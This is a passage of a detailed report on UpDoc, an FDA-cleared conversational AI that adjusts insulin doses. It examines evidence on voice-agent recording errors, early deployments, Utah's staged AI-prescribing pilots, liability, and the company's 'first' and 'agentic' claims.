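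A trial comparing UpDoc directly with d-Nav would need about 350 patients for an 80% chance of showing that UpDoc's effect on HbA1c was no more than 0.3 points worse. This assumes that the two products are equally effective and that HbA1c changes vary as much as they did in the d-Nav trial. Ruling out a small increase in severe hypoglycemia would take many more patients.

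## Experiments on language models that talk with patients

Since fixed rules compute UpDoc's doses, the main new risk from its language model is in the conversation. The model could record a wrong fact, miss one, or misstate a correct instruction. In the experiments below, researchers tested other systems on tasks similar to UpDoc's.

### How one misheard number could raise a dose

This example uses an invented patient and dosing rule. The patient takes 20 units of basal insulin a day. The rule adds 2 units if the average of three fasting readings is above 130 mg/dL, and any reading below 70 starts the plan's low-glucose protocol. The patient reports readings of 118, 122 and 65, but the agent records the last one as 165.

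The true reading of 65 should start the protocol. The patient would be told to eat something sweet, and the dose might go down. Even without the protocol, the dose would not go up, because the true average is (118 + 122 + 65) ÷ 3 ≈ 102. With the wrong reading of 165, the average is (118 + 122 + 165) ÷ 3 = 135, and the software raises the dose to 22 units. The patient gets no advice about the low reading and takes more insulin that evening.

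The dosing rule works correctly both times, so tests of the dosing code alone would not reveal the problem. Several safeguards might:

| Safeguard | Would it catch the error? | In UpDoc's public documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the number back | Yes, if the patient notices and the agent records the correction | No |
| Connected meter or sensor | Yes, because the patient doesn't have to say the number | Yes, but optional |
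| Rejecting impossible values | No, 165 is an ordinary reading | No |
| Questioning a sudden change | Perhaps, since 165 is 43 above the previous reading | No |
| 20% limit on a dose change | No, 2 units is 10% of 20 | Yes, as a default |
| Maximum dose | Only if the patient is already close to it | Yes |
| Symptom rules | Only if the patient reports a symptom, such as shakiness | Yes |
| Review after repeated decreases | No, the dose goes up | Yes |
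| List of past readings in the app | Yes, if the patient checks it | Yes |

UpDoc may have safeguards that its public documents don't mention. The documented safeguards most likely to catch this error depend on the patient to connect a meter, mention a symptom or check the list. A clinician who looked at the portal would see a reading of 165 and have little reason to doubt it.

Speech software sometimes adds a digit to the front of a number. *SpeakPay* (2026) describes a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, that the researchers adapted for payments in Nepali. It got exactly one number wrong in 25 of 60 test recordings, and one of its errors was to turn 800 into 5800. Commercial systems are much better at English, so these results don't show how often the error would happen with UpDoc.

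### Recording numbers and drug names

In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) tested how well voice agents record exact details, using 2026 voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In each of 200 tasks, a simulated caller with a computer-generated voice supplied a missing detail, such as a date, a phone number or a medication, and the agent had to save it without a mistake. The researchers ran every task with normal sound, with heavy background noise and with frequent interruptions.

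| Result | GPT-Realtime-2 (highest reasoning setting) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Grok Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recorded value was wrong | 69% | 65% | 42% |
| Errors corrected after the agent checked them | 27% | 37% | 24% |
| Tasks correct under all three sound conditions | 20% | 14% | 41% |

A text version of the agent got all 200 tasks right, so the difficulty was in the speech, not in understanding the task. This suggests that UpDoc patients who type their readings face a much smaller risk than those who speak them.

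Across the systems, agents were right under all three conditions for 60% of dates and 47% of phone numbers, but only 2% of medications.

UpDoc's task is easier than the experiment's in several ways. A glucose reading has only two or three digits, and the software already has a record of which insulin the clinician prescribed. In the experiment, half of the values were deliberately hard, and the agents had no list of possible drugs. The results therefore can't be used to estimate UpDoc's error rate.

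#### Whether reading values back helps

The agents could decide when to check a value. When Ray and Barres instead required them to ask for spelling, read the value back and get confirmation, the share of tasks they got right under all three conditions rose by 14 to 31 percentage points, and calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer. Even then, the best system succeeded on only 54% of tasks. Agents often repeated a mistake after the caller corrected it, or replaced it with another wrong value.

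A read-back also depends on the software recognizing the answer correctly. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of older systems, reports that Google's and Amazon's software got sounds such as "mm-hm" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no) wrong more than 90% of the time. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper by the developers of a phone-based clinical assistant, gives the example of software mistaking the Spanish "sí" for the letter C.

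UpDoc could avoid this problem because its patients have a phone screen in front of them. The app could show "165 mg/dL" in large type and wait for the patient to tap a button before using the number. *SpeakPay* recommends a similar confirmation step before a payment goes through.

#### Reporting several values at once

Agents are more likely to get something wrong when a patient has more to report. In a smaller test by Ray and Barres, agents that had to collect three details got each one right about 75% of the time but got all three right in 53% of calls. Checking each detail before moving on, and allowing another try, raised the success rate on tasks with several details from 64% to 82%.

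This matters most for UpDoc patients on basal-bolus plans, who have the most to report.

#### Accents and languages

Speech software that works well for one patient may work badly for another. Ray and Barres tested agents with five caller voices, and the gap between an agent's best and worst voice was 15 to 28 percentage points. None of the agents checked values more often for the voice it handled worst.

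*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 speech recognition systems on real speakers with African accents. It measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Whisper's large-v3 model had an error rate of 2% on a standard set of English audiobooks but 32% on simulated medical consultations in Nigeria. On the same consultations, OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had a rate of 31% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had 27%.

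The lowest rate, 18%, came from a system that the researchers' own company, Intron Health, had trained on African speech. The company has an interest in that result, but training on an accent plausibly helps. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) also reports much higher error rates for Nigerian-accented speech than for US accents and attributes the gap to the systems' training data.

Other English tests give much lower rates. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of recent dictation systems, one version of Gemini got 1.8% of English words wrong and Deepgram's system got 6.6% wrong. A low average error rate can still hide serious problems for some patients. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that systems can make many critical errors when speakers switch languages in a medical conversation, even if overall accuracy looks acceptable.

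### Turning a conversation into structured facts

After recognizing the words, the software must put the right facts in the right fields. Acosta, Adams and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Voice-guided Orchestrated Intelligence for Clinical Evaluation (VOICE)* with a stroke-assessment agent built on a December 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o voice model. Three volunteers without medical training used the agent to examine actors in ten simulated cases.

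The agent recorded the glucose information correctly in all ten cases. This is encouraging, but a system that got one value in four wrong would still have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). In at least one of the ten cases, the volunteer said that no measurement was available, so there was no number to record.

The agent made more mistakes with other facts. When one volunteer mentioned a diabetes drug, the agent recorded a blood thinner that the patient did not take. In another case, it recorded arm weakness although the volunteer had said there was none. Errors like these would matter to UpDoc, which has to record medication use and symptoms.

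#### Small errors that change the meaning

In *Beyond WER* (2026), Jiang, Guo and colleagues studied how background noise affects the medical facts that a language model extracts from transcribed consultations. They added sounds such as office noise or other people's speech to recordings of 272 simulated consultations. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the recordings, and Qwen3-235B, a 2025 language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, extracted the facts. The researchers kept the language model and its settings the same, so any difference came from the noise.

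Steady background noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe outputs. A few wrong words could change the meaning. "Two hours" of pain became "two days", and the three or four flights of stairs a patient could climb became three or four steps. With UpDoc's agent, losing the word "didn't" from "I didn't take my insulin" would turn a missed dose into one the patient had taken.

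Jiang and colleagues reduced the number of unsafe outputs by requiring the model to support important facts with exact quotes from the transcript. This catches facts that the model makes up, but not errors in the transcript itself. If the speech software had wrongly written "165", the quote would still match.

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians judge errors that Google's Chirp and Deepgram's Nova-3 made when transcribing 42 conversations. Half were routine calls in which an agent based on a language model checked on real patients after cataract surgery, and the others were mock consultations. The clinicians compared 298 incorrect transcriptions with what the patients had said and rated whether each error changed their understanding of the patient's condition.

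Most errors made no difference, but some had a significant clinical impact, and the word error rate was a poor guide to which ones did. That rate alone would therefore not show how safely UpDoc's agent records readings and symptoms.

### Passing on a fixed instruction

A correct calculation doesn't help if the patient hears the wrong dose. Ray and Barres used another AI model to compare the agents' speech with the text they were supposed to say. It flagged clear and potentially confusing mismatches, such as missing, added or mispronounced words, in 2.1% to 4.1% of the replies it checked. In a sample that the researchers compared with human judgments, about a fifth of the flags were false alarms.

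*EVA-Bench* (2026) reports that another voice system repeatedly left the K out of flight number SK915, and that OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 swapped letters in a policy number. A spoken dose is usually simpler than these codes, but it has little redundancy. If the agent drops the "two" from "twenty-two", the patient still hears a believable dose. The written instruction in UpDoc's app would help a patient who checks it.

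Another risk is that in longer conversations, the agent might add its own advice after giving the correct instruction. Suppose the plan says 22 units, and the patient asks, "I'm still at 250. Should I take a bit extra?" The safe reply is to stay within the plan or refer the patient to the clinician. UpDoc's public documents don't describe how the agent handles such questions.

In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested language models on questions from caregivers of children with type 1 diabetes. Insulin on board is insulin from an earlier injection that is still working, and giving more without accounting for it can cause hypoglycemia. All four models they tested through programming interfaces, and both they tested through chat apps, sometimes recommended insulin without a clear warning about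 this risk.

Language models can also choose unsuitable doses when they have no fixed rule. Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Action*, gave ChatGPT the records of 60 patients with gestational diabetes, which develops during pregnancy. Its recommended starting doses averaged 13.3 units a day more than the clinicians' (95% interval 7.7 to 18.9). UpDoc's fixed rules avoid this problem for the dose in the plan, but they protect the patient fully only if the agent doesn't also give informal dosing advice.

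These experiments don't test whether an agent can repeat a fixed insulin instruction accurately over several turns of conversation. Researchers could test this by having people ask for the dose again, mention an old dose or argue for a different one, and then comparing each of the agent's answers with the plan.

### Recognizing symptoms that need attention

General health chatbots have performed poorly in some tests of how well they judge the urgency of a case. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI introduced in 2026. The tool underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of written cases that were clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that patients could manage at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) responds that the test's format also affects the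 results, so failure rates in ordinary use could differ.

UpDoc's agent has a narrower task. Any symptom outside the plan locks the software, so the agent doesn't need to judge whether a new symptom is dangerous. This should prevent many of the errors ChatGPT Health made, as long as the agent recognizes when a patient mentions a symptom.

Vague descriptions are harder. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of the message "I feel dizzy," where the right next step is to ask a specific follow-up question. UpDoc's agent would also need to ask one to determine whether the dizziness matches a symptom in the patient's plan.

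False alarms matter as well as missed symptoms. If the agent records a symptom that the patient denied, as happened in the stroke experiment, the software could lock unnecessarily. Patients might also stop mentioning minor complaints if each one interrupted their treatment.

### Why good models can fail with real people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a randomized experiment led by the University of Oxford. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search.

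| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a language model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and were worse at identifying conditions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds or more of the conversations, but participants often left it out of their answers.

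The researchers read 30 conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer but added wrong suggestions after the participant supplied more details. In another two, participants described nearly the same symptoms of a brain hemorrhage, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

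UpDoc avoids some of these problems. Its patients don't have to diagnose themselves or choose from several suggestions, since they receive one instruction from a plan. The agent can also ask for each reading and dose. Symptoms are harder to collect because patients may not know which ones matter. Someone who has felt shaky at night might not mention it unless the agent asks.

The experiment took place from August to October 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. Newer models would probably give better medical advice and ask better questions, but better medical knowledge alone doesn't help if a patient never mentions an important symptom.

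Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results poorly predicted which situations real people would find difficult. This is a reason to be cautious about tests with simulated callers, including those by Ray and Barres. UpDoc's human factors study used real patients, but its detailed results are unpublished.

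### Trials in chronic disease care

Some studies of conversational AI in chronic disease care have had favorable results. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta used voice agents to call 2,000 people with high blood pressure, most of them 65 or older. The agents asked patients for a recent reading or had them take one during the call. The agents used large language models, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Integrating technology into care*.

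Emory Healthcare's AI agents had a task similar to UpDoc's because patients had to report numbers by voice. Over ten weeks, the agents reached 85% of the patients. Of those reached, 67% completed the call and 60% provided a reading that met the requirements, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Emory Healthcare enlists AI agents for at-home cardiac care*). The agents passed calls to clinicians if a reading was outside safe limits or the patient reported a symptom such as chest pain, according to Digital Watch (*Older patients report high satisfaction with AI blood pressure support*).

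Emory's official quality rating for blood pressure control rose from one star to four. Some of the improvement may have come from having recent readings for more patients rather than from lower blood pressure. The study had no control group and did not compare the AI's calls with human ones, as Medical Dialogues noted in *AI helped older adults report accurate blood pressure readings at home*. The study shows that many older patients will give readings to a voice agent, but it didn't test what happens when software uses those readings to change a drug dose.

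A randomized trial in the US provides stronger evidence on outcomes, though in people who did not yet have diabetes. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, reports that Mathioudakis and colleagues compared an AI-led prevention program with human coaching in 368 adults with prediabetes. The two were about equally effective, with 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the coached group meeting a combined goal for weight, activity and HbA1c after 12 months. The trial is not clear evidence about language models, because the review classes the program as conversational or adaptive AI, a group that also includes the Stanford trial, whose software had no large language model.

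Researchers in China tested an AI app for type 2 diabetes in a controlled experiment with 40 patients. *Design and Evaluation of an AI-Driven Personalized Mobile App* (2025) reports that patients who used it knew significantly more about their disease after four weeks. The app also answered 97.5% of 200 medical questions correctly. Greater knowledge may help patients manage their diabetes, but it doesn't show that their glucose improved.

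In *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on such agents for diabetes, heart disease and related conditions. They noted that little is understood about how the agents try to change patients' behavior, or how openly developers describe those methods. This makes it hard to apply a good result from one agent to another. For example, two products may both use a language model to talk with patients, while only one checks each number before acting on it.

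## What is known from use with patients

Data from UpDoc's own patients would be the most direct evidence of how well its agent works. Four US health systems are introducing the software, but as of early December 2026 no start date, patient count or result from any of them was publicly available.

### The four deployments

UpDoc and the press have described the deployments only in general terms:

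| Health system | Reported progress |
|---|---|
| UCSF Health | Launch planned for 2024; initial deployment in June 2026; already deployed by September |
| Stanford Health Care | Launch planned for 2024; deployment under way in August 2026 |
| Cleveland Clinic | Initial deployment in June 2026; already deployed by September |
| Allegheny Health Network | Initial deployment in June 2026; pilot still planned in July |

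Axios reported the plans for 2024. UpDoc did not have FDA clearance until December 2025, which probably explains much of the delay. "Deployed" could mean that patients are using the software, or only that the health system has installed it and trained its staff.

In its June announcement, UpDoc quoted executives from UCSF and Allegheny but nobody from Cleveland Clinic. The UCSF executive, Desi Kotis, spoke about the potential of clinical AI and did not mention any patients using the product.

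Allegheny's plan is the most detailed. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette described it on 21 July in an article that Simplify's *UpDoc* page reproduces. Primary care doctors will select patients with type 2 diabetes and set an acceptable glucose range for each. The agent will regularly call or text these patients, ask about symptoms, insulin and glucose, and recommend medication changes. If a patient's glucose still stays out of range, the agent will advise the patient to contact the doctor.

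That last step depends on the patient. Someone who ignores the advice could stay out of range for weeks unless the software also alerts the clinic, and the article mentions no such alert. Recording errors are also harder to catch on a phone call, because the patient can't see which number the agent has recorded without opening the app.

Allegheny's doctors will be able to review every interaction in the patient's electronic health record. In June, Allegheny called the connection to those records a "future integration", and the July article repeats that statement. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that about 90% of the work is the same at every health system and that the connection is mandatory. If it is mandatory, Allegheny's patients had probably not started by July. UpDoc has not said which of the other three systems have a working connection.

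Vakili also said physicians still double-check the system because real-world use brings unknowns that studies don't. He did not say whether these physicians work for UpDoc or for the health systems, or what share of the agent's decisions they check.

The chronology Innolitics published in June lists one registered study, the founders' Stanford trial of the earlier system. UpDoc's federal research award will pay for further trials, but those will be on heart failure.

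### What routine use can show

A large deployment can reveal errors that are too rare for a small trial to detect. If a serious dosing error happened once in every 2,000 months of patient use, the Stanford trial would have had only about a 1.5% chance of including one, because its 16 voice patients used their system for about 30 months in total. A thousand patients using UpDoc for a year (12,000 months of use) would experience about six such errors.

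Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the agency publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. The FDA lists recalls separately, including those that a company resolves with a software update. But somebody has to notice an error before it can be reported. If a patient has hypoglycemia after the agent mishears a reading, the patient and the doctor may both blame a skipped meal, and nobody will file a report. Because errors can be missed this way, and because the product is new and has an unknown number of users, finding no reports would be weak evidence that it is safe.

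Routine use can also show how many patients stop checking in and how much staff time the software takes. The Stanford trial left both questions open.

Clinics will find it hard to show that UpDoc lowers glucose. Doctors tend to enroll patients whose recent results are poor, and such results often improve by chance. Some patients will also start another drug or change their diet. In the TeleDiab-2 trial, HbA1c fell by 0.92 points under standard care alone. A clinic could therefore report a fall of that size among UpDoc patients even if the software had no effect.

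A comparison group would solve this problem, and a pilot offers an easy way to create one. If a clinic can enroll only 50 of 100 suitable patients at first, it could choose the 50 at random and compare them with those still waiting. Allegheny instead plans to have doctors select the patients. Doctors may choose people who are comfortable with technology, who might do better than others in any program.

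### Utah's staged supervision

Utah has published much more about how it supervises AI that prescribes drugs. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. In January 2026, the state agreed to do this for Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions.

The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of Doctronic's pilot in Utah. In the first, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the AI issues the renewal and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the first phase lasts for 250 patients.

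Since October 2026, Utah has also let an AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. This pilot also has three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Two other Utah pilots approved at about the same time could also eventually run without human review of each case (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

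The early stages are likely to reveal common problems but can miss rare ones. If physicians found no serious error in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If they found none in 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but not for insulin, because one wrong dose can put a patient in hospital.

Utah's prescription renewal pilot excludes the kind of work UpDoc does. Doctronic's AI, which the pilot uses, may not change a treatment plan, and co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company had excluded all injectable drugs for safety. UpDoc changes doses of insulin, an injectable drug, and the FDA documents on it don't require a physician to approve the first 100 patients' doses.

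A reasonable argument for the difference is that Doctronic's AI decides whether a renewal is appropriate, while UpDoc's fixed rules carry out a plan that the clinician has already approved. But that doesn't address mistakes in the conversation, and staged review would be manageable at first. A clinic with 100 patients and a dose change every eight days, as in the Stanford trial, would have 12 or 13 changes to check each day. Vakili's comment about double-checking suggests that some health systems may already do this.

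### Results of the renewal pilot

Doctronic's physicians reviewed the AI's decisions during the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the percentages in Fierce Healthcare's article and in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* work out roughly as follows:

| Result | Per 1,000 requests |
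|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither physician accepted the renewal on the information available | 22 |
| AI referred the case and the physician agreed | 193 |
| AI referred the case and the physician found this overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Counting the second physician's opinion raises this to 97%, but that figure is biased in the AI's favor. The second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had not agreed, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer figure would have required the second physician to also review some of the renewals the first had accepted.

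The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set a stricter test for another pilot. Legion, a company whose AI also handles renewals, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short, although the two pilots may not count agreement the same way.

The physicians also judged each renewal by the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI never asked about a side effect, the physician might approve the renewal without knowing about it. A clinician who reviews UpDoc's doses has the same problem when the AI mishears a reading. Access to other medical records can help, and the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require it for Doctronic. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides later listed improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

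After about three months, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious incidents and that no disagreement between the AI and a physician carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, so the state has started an independent evaluation.

After seven months, Doctronic was still in its first phase, in which a physician could stop a mistake by the AI. The results therefore don't show how safe the AI would be without a physician.

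Utah's medical board objected even to this arrangement. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but it has since set up a joint working group with the board.

### What UpDoc's health systems could publish

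Doctronic must report to the state every month on how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm it knows about. These duties appear in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which also requires excerpts from a random sample of cases. UpDoc's health systems could adapt this list for insulin:

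| Measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Patients invited, enrolled and still active after 3, 6 and 12 months | Results from active users alone leave out people who struggled |
| Readings, doses and symptoms that the agent recorded incorrectly | Tests of the dosing code can't reveal these errors |
| Doses that clinicians overruled, with their reasons | Shows where the plan or the software failed |
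| Severe hypoglycemia and emergency visits per patient per year | Too much insulin is the main danger |
| Number and length of system locks, and insulin taken during them | A lock could interrupt treatment |
| Staff minutes per patient, including setup and follow-up | Shows whether clinicians can really care for more people |
| Change in HbA1c, compared with similar patients in usual care | Separates the software's effect from other causes |

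To measure recording errors, staff would have to listen to a random sample of conversations, with the patients' consent, because a transcript can contain the same mistakes as the agent's record. Health systems should also break down the results by age, accent and language.

### Who answers for an error

UpDoc has not said publicly who would be liable if a patient came to harm. The company promises "traceable accountability", and Vakili emphasizes that the physician authorizes the agent's actions in advance and still manages the patient. This suggests that the clinician remains responsible for the treatment, but it's unclear who would be liable for a software error. UpDoc's contracts with the health systems could divide the cost of a claim, but they are not public.

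Under general US legal principles, the answer would depend on what went wrong:

- **The plan was unsafe.** If a clinician entered a maximum dose that was far too high, the patient could bring a malpractice claim against the clinician, and often against the employer too.
- **The software made the mistake.** If the agent recorded 65 as 165 and the dose went up, the clinician's plan was sound, and UpDoc would be the more natural target of a claim.
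- **Nobody acted on a warning.** If the portal showed repeated low readings and the clinic did nothing, the clinician or the health system could be at fault even if the software worked as designed.

FDA clearance would not generally protect UpDoc from such claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue the maker of a 510(k)-cleared pacemaker under state law, partly because the 510(k) process focuses on equivalence rather than safety. A patient would still have to prove what happened, and courts have not always treated software as a product under liability law. A recording of the conversation could be decisive, but UpDoc has not disclosed whether it keeps the audio.

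Putting every interaction in the health record could also shift some responsibility to doctors. A doctor with 50 patients who check in daily would receive about 1,500 entries a month, too many to read carefully. After an injury, though, a lawyer could point to the one entry that showed a problem. Health systems therefore need to decide in advance which events require a clinician's attention and how quickly someone must respond.

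Utah's agreements address responsibility more directly. They make Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its service, and injured patients keep their right to seek compensation. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state's slides later listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability" but did not give the new wording.

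The acne agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is more cautious about patients' rights. Its clause preserving legal remedies refers to people who are "physically harmed" and makes an exception for the rules that the state has waived. UpDoc's patients don't depend on such a waiver, because a licensed clinician prescribes their insulin plan. But they would need to know the terms of use and the health system's contract with UpDoc to tell who has agreed to pay if the agent gets a number wrong.

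## The announcement's claims checked against the record

A hospital that contracts with UpDoc may rely heavily on the FDA's clearance. Rohit Chandra, Cleveland Clinic's chief digital officer, said it "was an important factor" in the decision to pilot the platform, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026). It therefore matters how much of UpDoc's June announcement the clearance covers. The announcement presented the product as a first, as an agent, and as a platform for real-time care and care coordination.

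### Whether UpDoc was first

UpDoc was first only if its cleared software contains a patient-facing language model and no earlier device did. The December file does not name a model, so the company's statement is the only public evidence that there is one.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices can't show whether UpDoc uses a language model. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency compiles the list mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries and device classifications. UpDoc's summaries contain neither "artificial intelligence" nor "machine learning", so such a search could easily miss the product. The list also doesn't mark which devices use language models. The FDA plans to explore ways of tagging those devices and encourages companies to mention language models in their public summaries, which UpDoc did not do.

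The list also lags behind the FDA's decisions. *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025) noted that the agency had not updated it between September 2024 and July 2025. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the list contained 691 devices in October 2023, but the September 2026 version has 807 with decisions made by October 2023, so about one in seven was missing (116 ÷ 807 ≈ 14%).

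Earlier surveys give UpDoc's claim some support. IntuitionLabs cites one from October 2023 and another of 1,016 authorizations up to December 2024, and neither found a language model. *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) also states that the FDA had authorized none for clinical decision support. But a survey of public summaries would have found no language model in UpDoc either, so such a survey could have missed an earlier device.

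News coverage adds little because most of it repeats the company's claims. McGuireWoods called UpDoc "the first" in its headline, but in the text it wrote "what the company describes as the first."

#### Rival products

Several other products have a partial claim to be first. In August 2025 the FDA cleared Eko Foundation Analysis Software with Transformers, which uses the type of neural network behind most language models but analyzes heart recordings and doesn't talk with patients. Bunkerhill Health's Carebricks platform combines FDA-cleared image analysis with reasoning by a language model to support follow-up care, according to HIT Consultant. The reported clearance is for an algorithm that finds calcium deposits on chest scans, not for a model that converses with patients.

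RecovryAI comes closer to challenging UpDoc's claim to be first. On 3 March 2026, the FDA gave a breakthrough device designation to its chatbot, which talks with patients recovering from surgery at home. Future Humanism (2026) called this the first such designation for generative AI that interacts directly with patients. A designation brings more contact with FDA reviewers and a faster review, but it doesn't allow the company to sell the device, so both claims can be true. The article presented the designation as the moment when generative AI in healthcare began to reach patients. The FDA had cleared UpDoc ten weeks earlier, but UpDoc had not yet announced it.

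UpDoc didn't specify whether it meant the first patient-facing language model device in the world or the first with FDA clearance. In 2025, before UpDoc's clearance, the German company Validated Medical Information obtained a European certificate for Prof. Valmed, a language model product that answers clinical questions from medical literature. Prof. Valmed is for health professionals, so it doesn't contradict UpDoc's claim. A patient-facing product could exist in Europe without attracting much attention, because private bodies issue the certificates and the EU was still phasing in its public device database in 2026.

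DreaMed Diabetes makes a different claim to be first. *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026) describes MODI as the first cleared product to automatically optimize insulin from glucose-monitoring data for type 2 patients on both basal-only and multiple-injection regimens. But UpDoc's indications already covered insulin instructions for both regimens, with readings from a continuous glucose monitor if the patient has one. DreaMed's claim is true only if read more narrowly, for instance if "optimize" excludes software that follows a clinician's dosing rule.

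No earlier FDA clearance of a patient-facing language model is known, so UpDoc's claim is probably true for the United States. The company could make the claim much easier to verify by naming the model and confirming that the version the FDA reviewed used it. The claim applies only to cleared products. Weissman and colleagues found that two popular language models readily gave advice resembling a medical device's, although neither had FDA authorization for that purpose.

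### Which kind of agent the FDA cleared

"Agentic" is not an FDA device category. The FDA discussed agentic systems in a paper on generative AI in August 2026, eight months after it cleared UpDoc, but Covington (2026) stresses that the paper is not guidance. The announcement's use of the word can therefore be checked only against ordinary definitions, such as the narrow and broad senses that Innolitics distinguishes.

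| Ability | Sense of "agent" | In the cleared software? |
|---|---|---|
| Engages with the patient between visits | Narrow | Yes |
| Collects and records information | Narrow | Yes |
| Carries out steps a clinician has authorized | Narrow | Yes, by changing insulin doses |
| Refers cases outside the plan to a person | Narrow | Yes, by locking or asking for a review |
| Sets its own treatment goal | Broad | No, it works toward the plan's glucose target |
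| Chooses its own tools | Broad | No sign of this |
| Makes a diagnosis or selects a drug | Broad | No |
| Rewrites the treatment plan | Broad | No, it changes doses within the plan |

The cleared software is an agent in the narrow sense. The language model may have some freedom within the conversation, such as choosing what to ask next, but the public file doesn't show how much.

UpDoc's claim to be the *first* cleared agent is harder to justify. d-Nav also collects readings and changes insulin doses without a clinician approving each change. Automated insulin pumps go further, adjusting insulin every few minutes without asking the patient. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. UpDoc was not the first if an agent only has to act on its own, and the cleared version doesn't qualify if an agent has to choose its own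 goals and tools. The claim is strongest if "agentic" means that software both converses with patients and acts on what they report.

Vakili's comparison with coding agents suggests more freedom than UpDoc's dosing software has. A coding agent typically decides which files to open, which commands to run and how to fix its own mistakes, while UpDoc's software applies a rule that the clinician has already chosen. The comparison may have been a forecast rather than a description of the cleared product, since Vakili was describing in the UpDoc release what clinicians "will be able to" do in a new era.

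### Real-time care and care coordination

The release's example of a patient with drifting glucose goes beyond the indications for use, the FDA-reviewed statement of what the device is for. The table compares the functions described in the release with that statement and the rest of the FDA's file.

| Function in the release | In the indications? | Closest function in the FDA's file |
|---|---|---|
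| Spots a glucose trend | Partly | Compares readings with the plan's target |
| Adjusts insulin within approved limits | Yes | Computes the next insulin instruction |
| Triggers a follow-up test | No | Can tell the patient to check their blood sugar |
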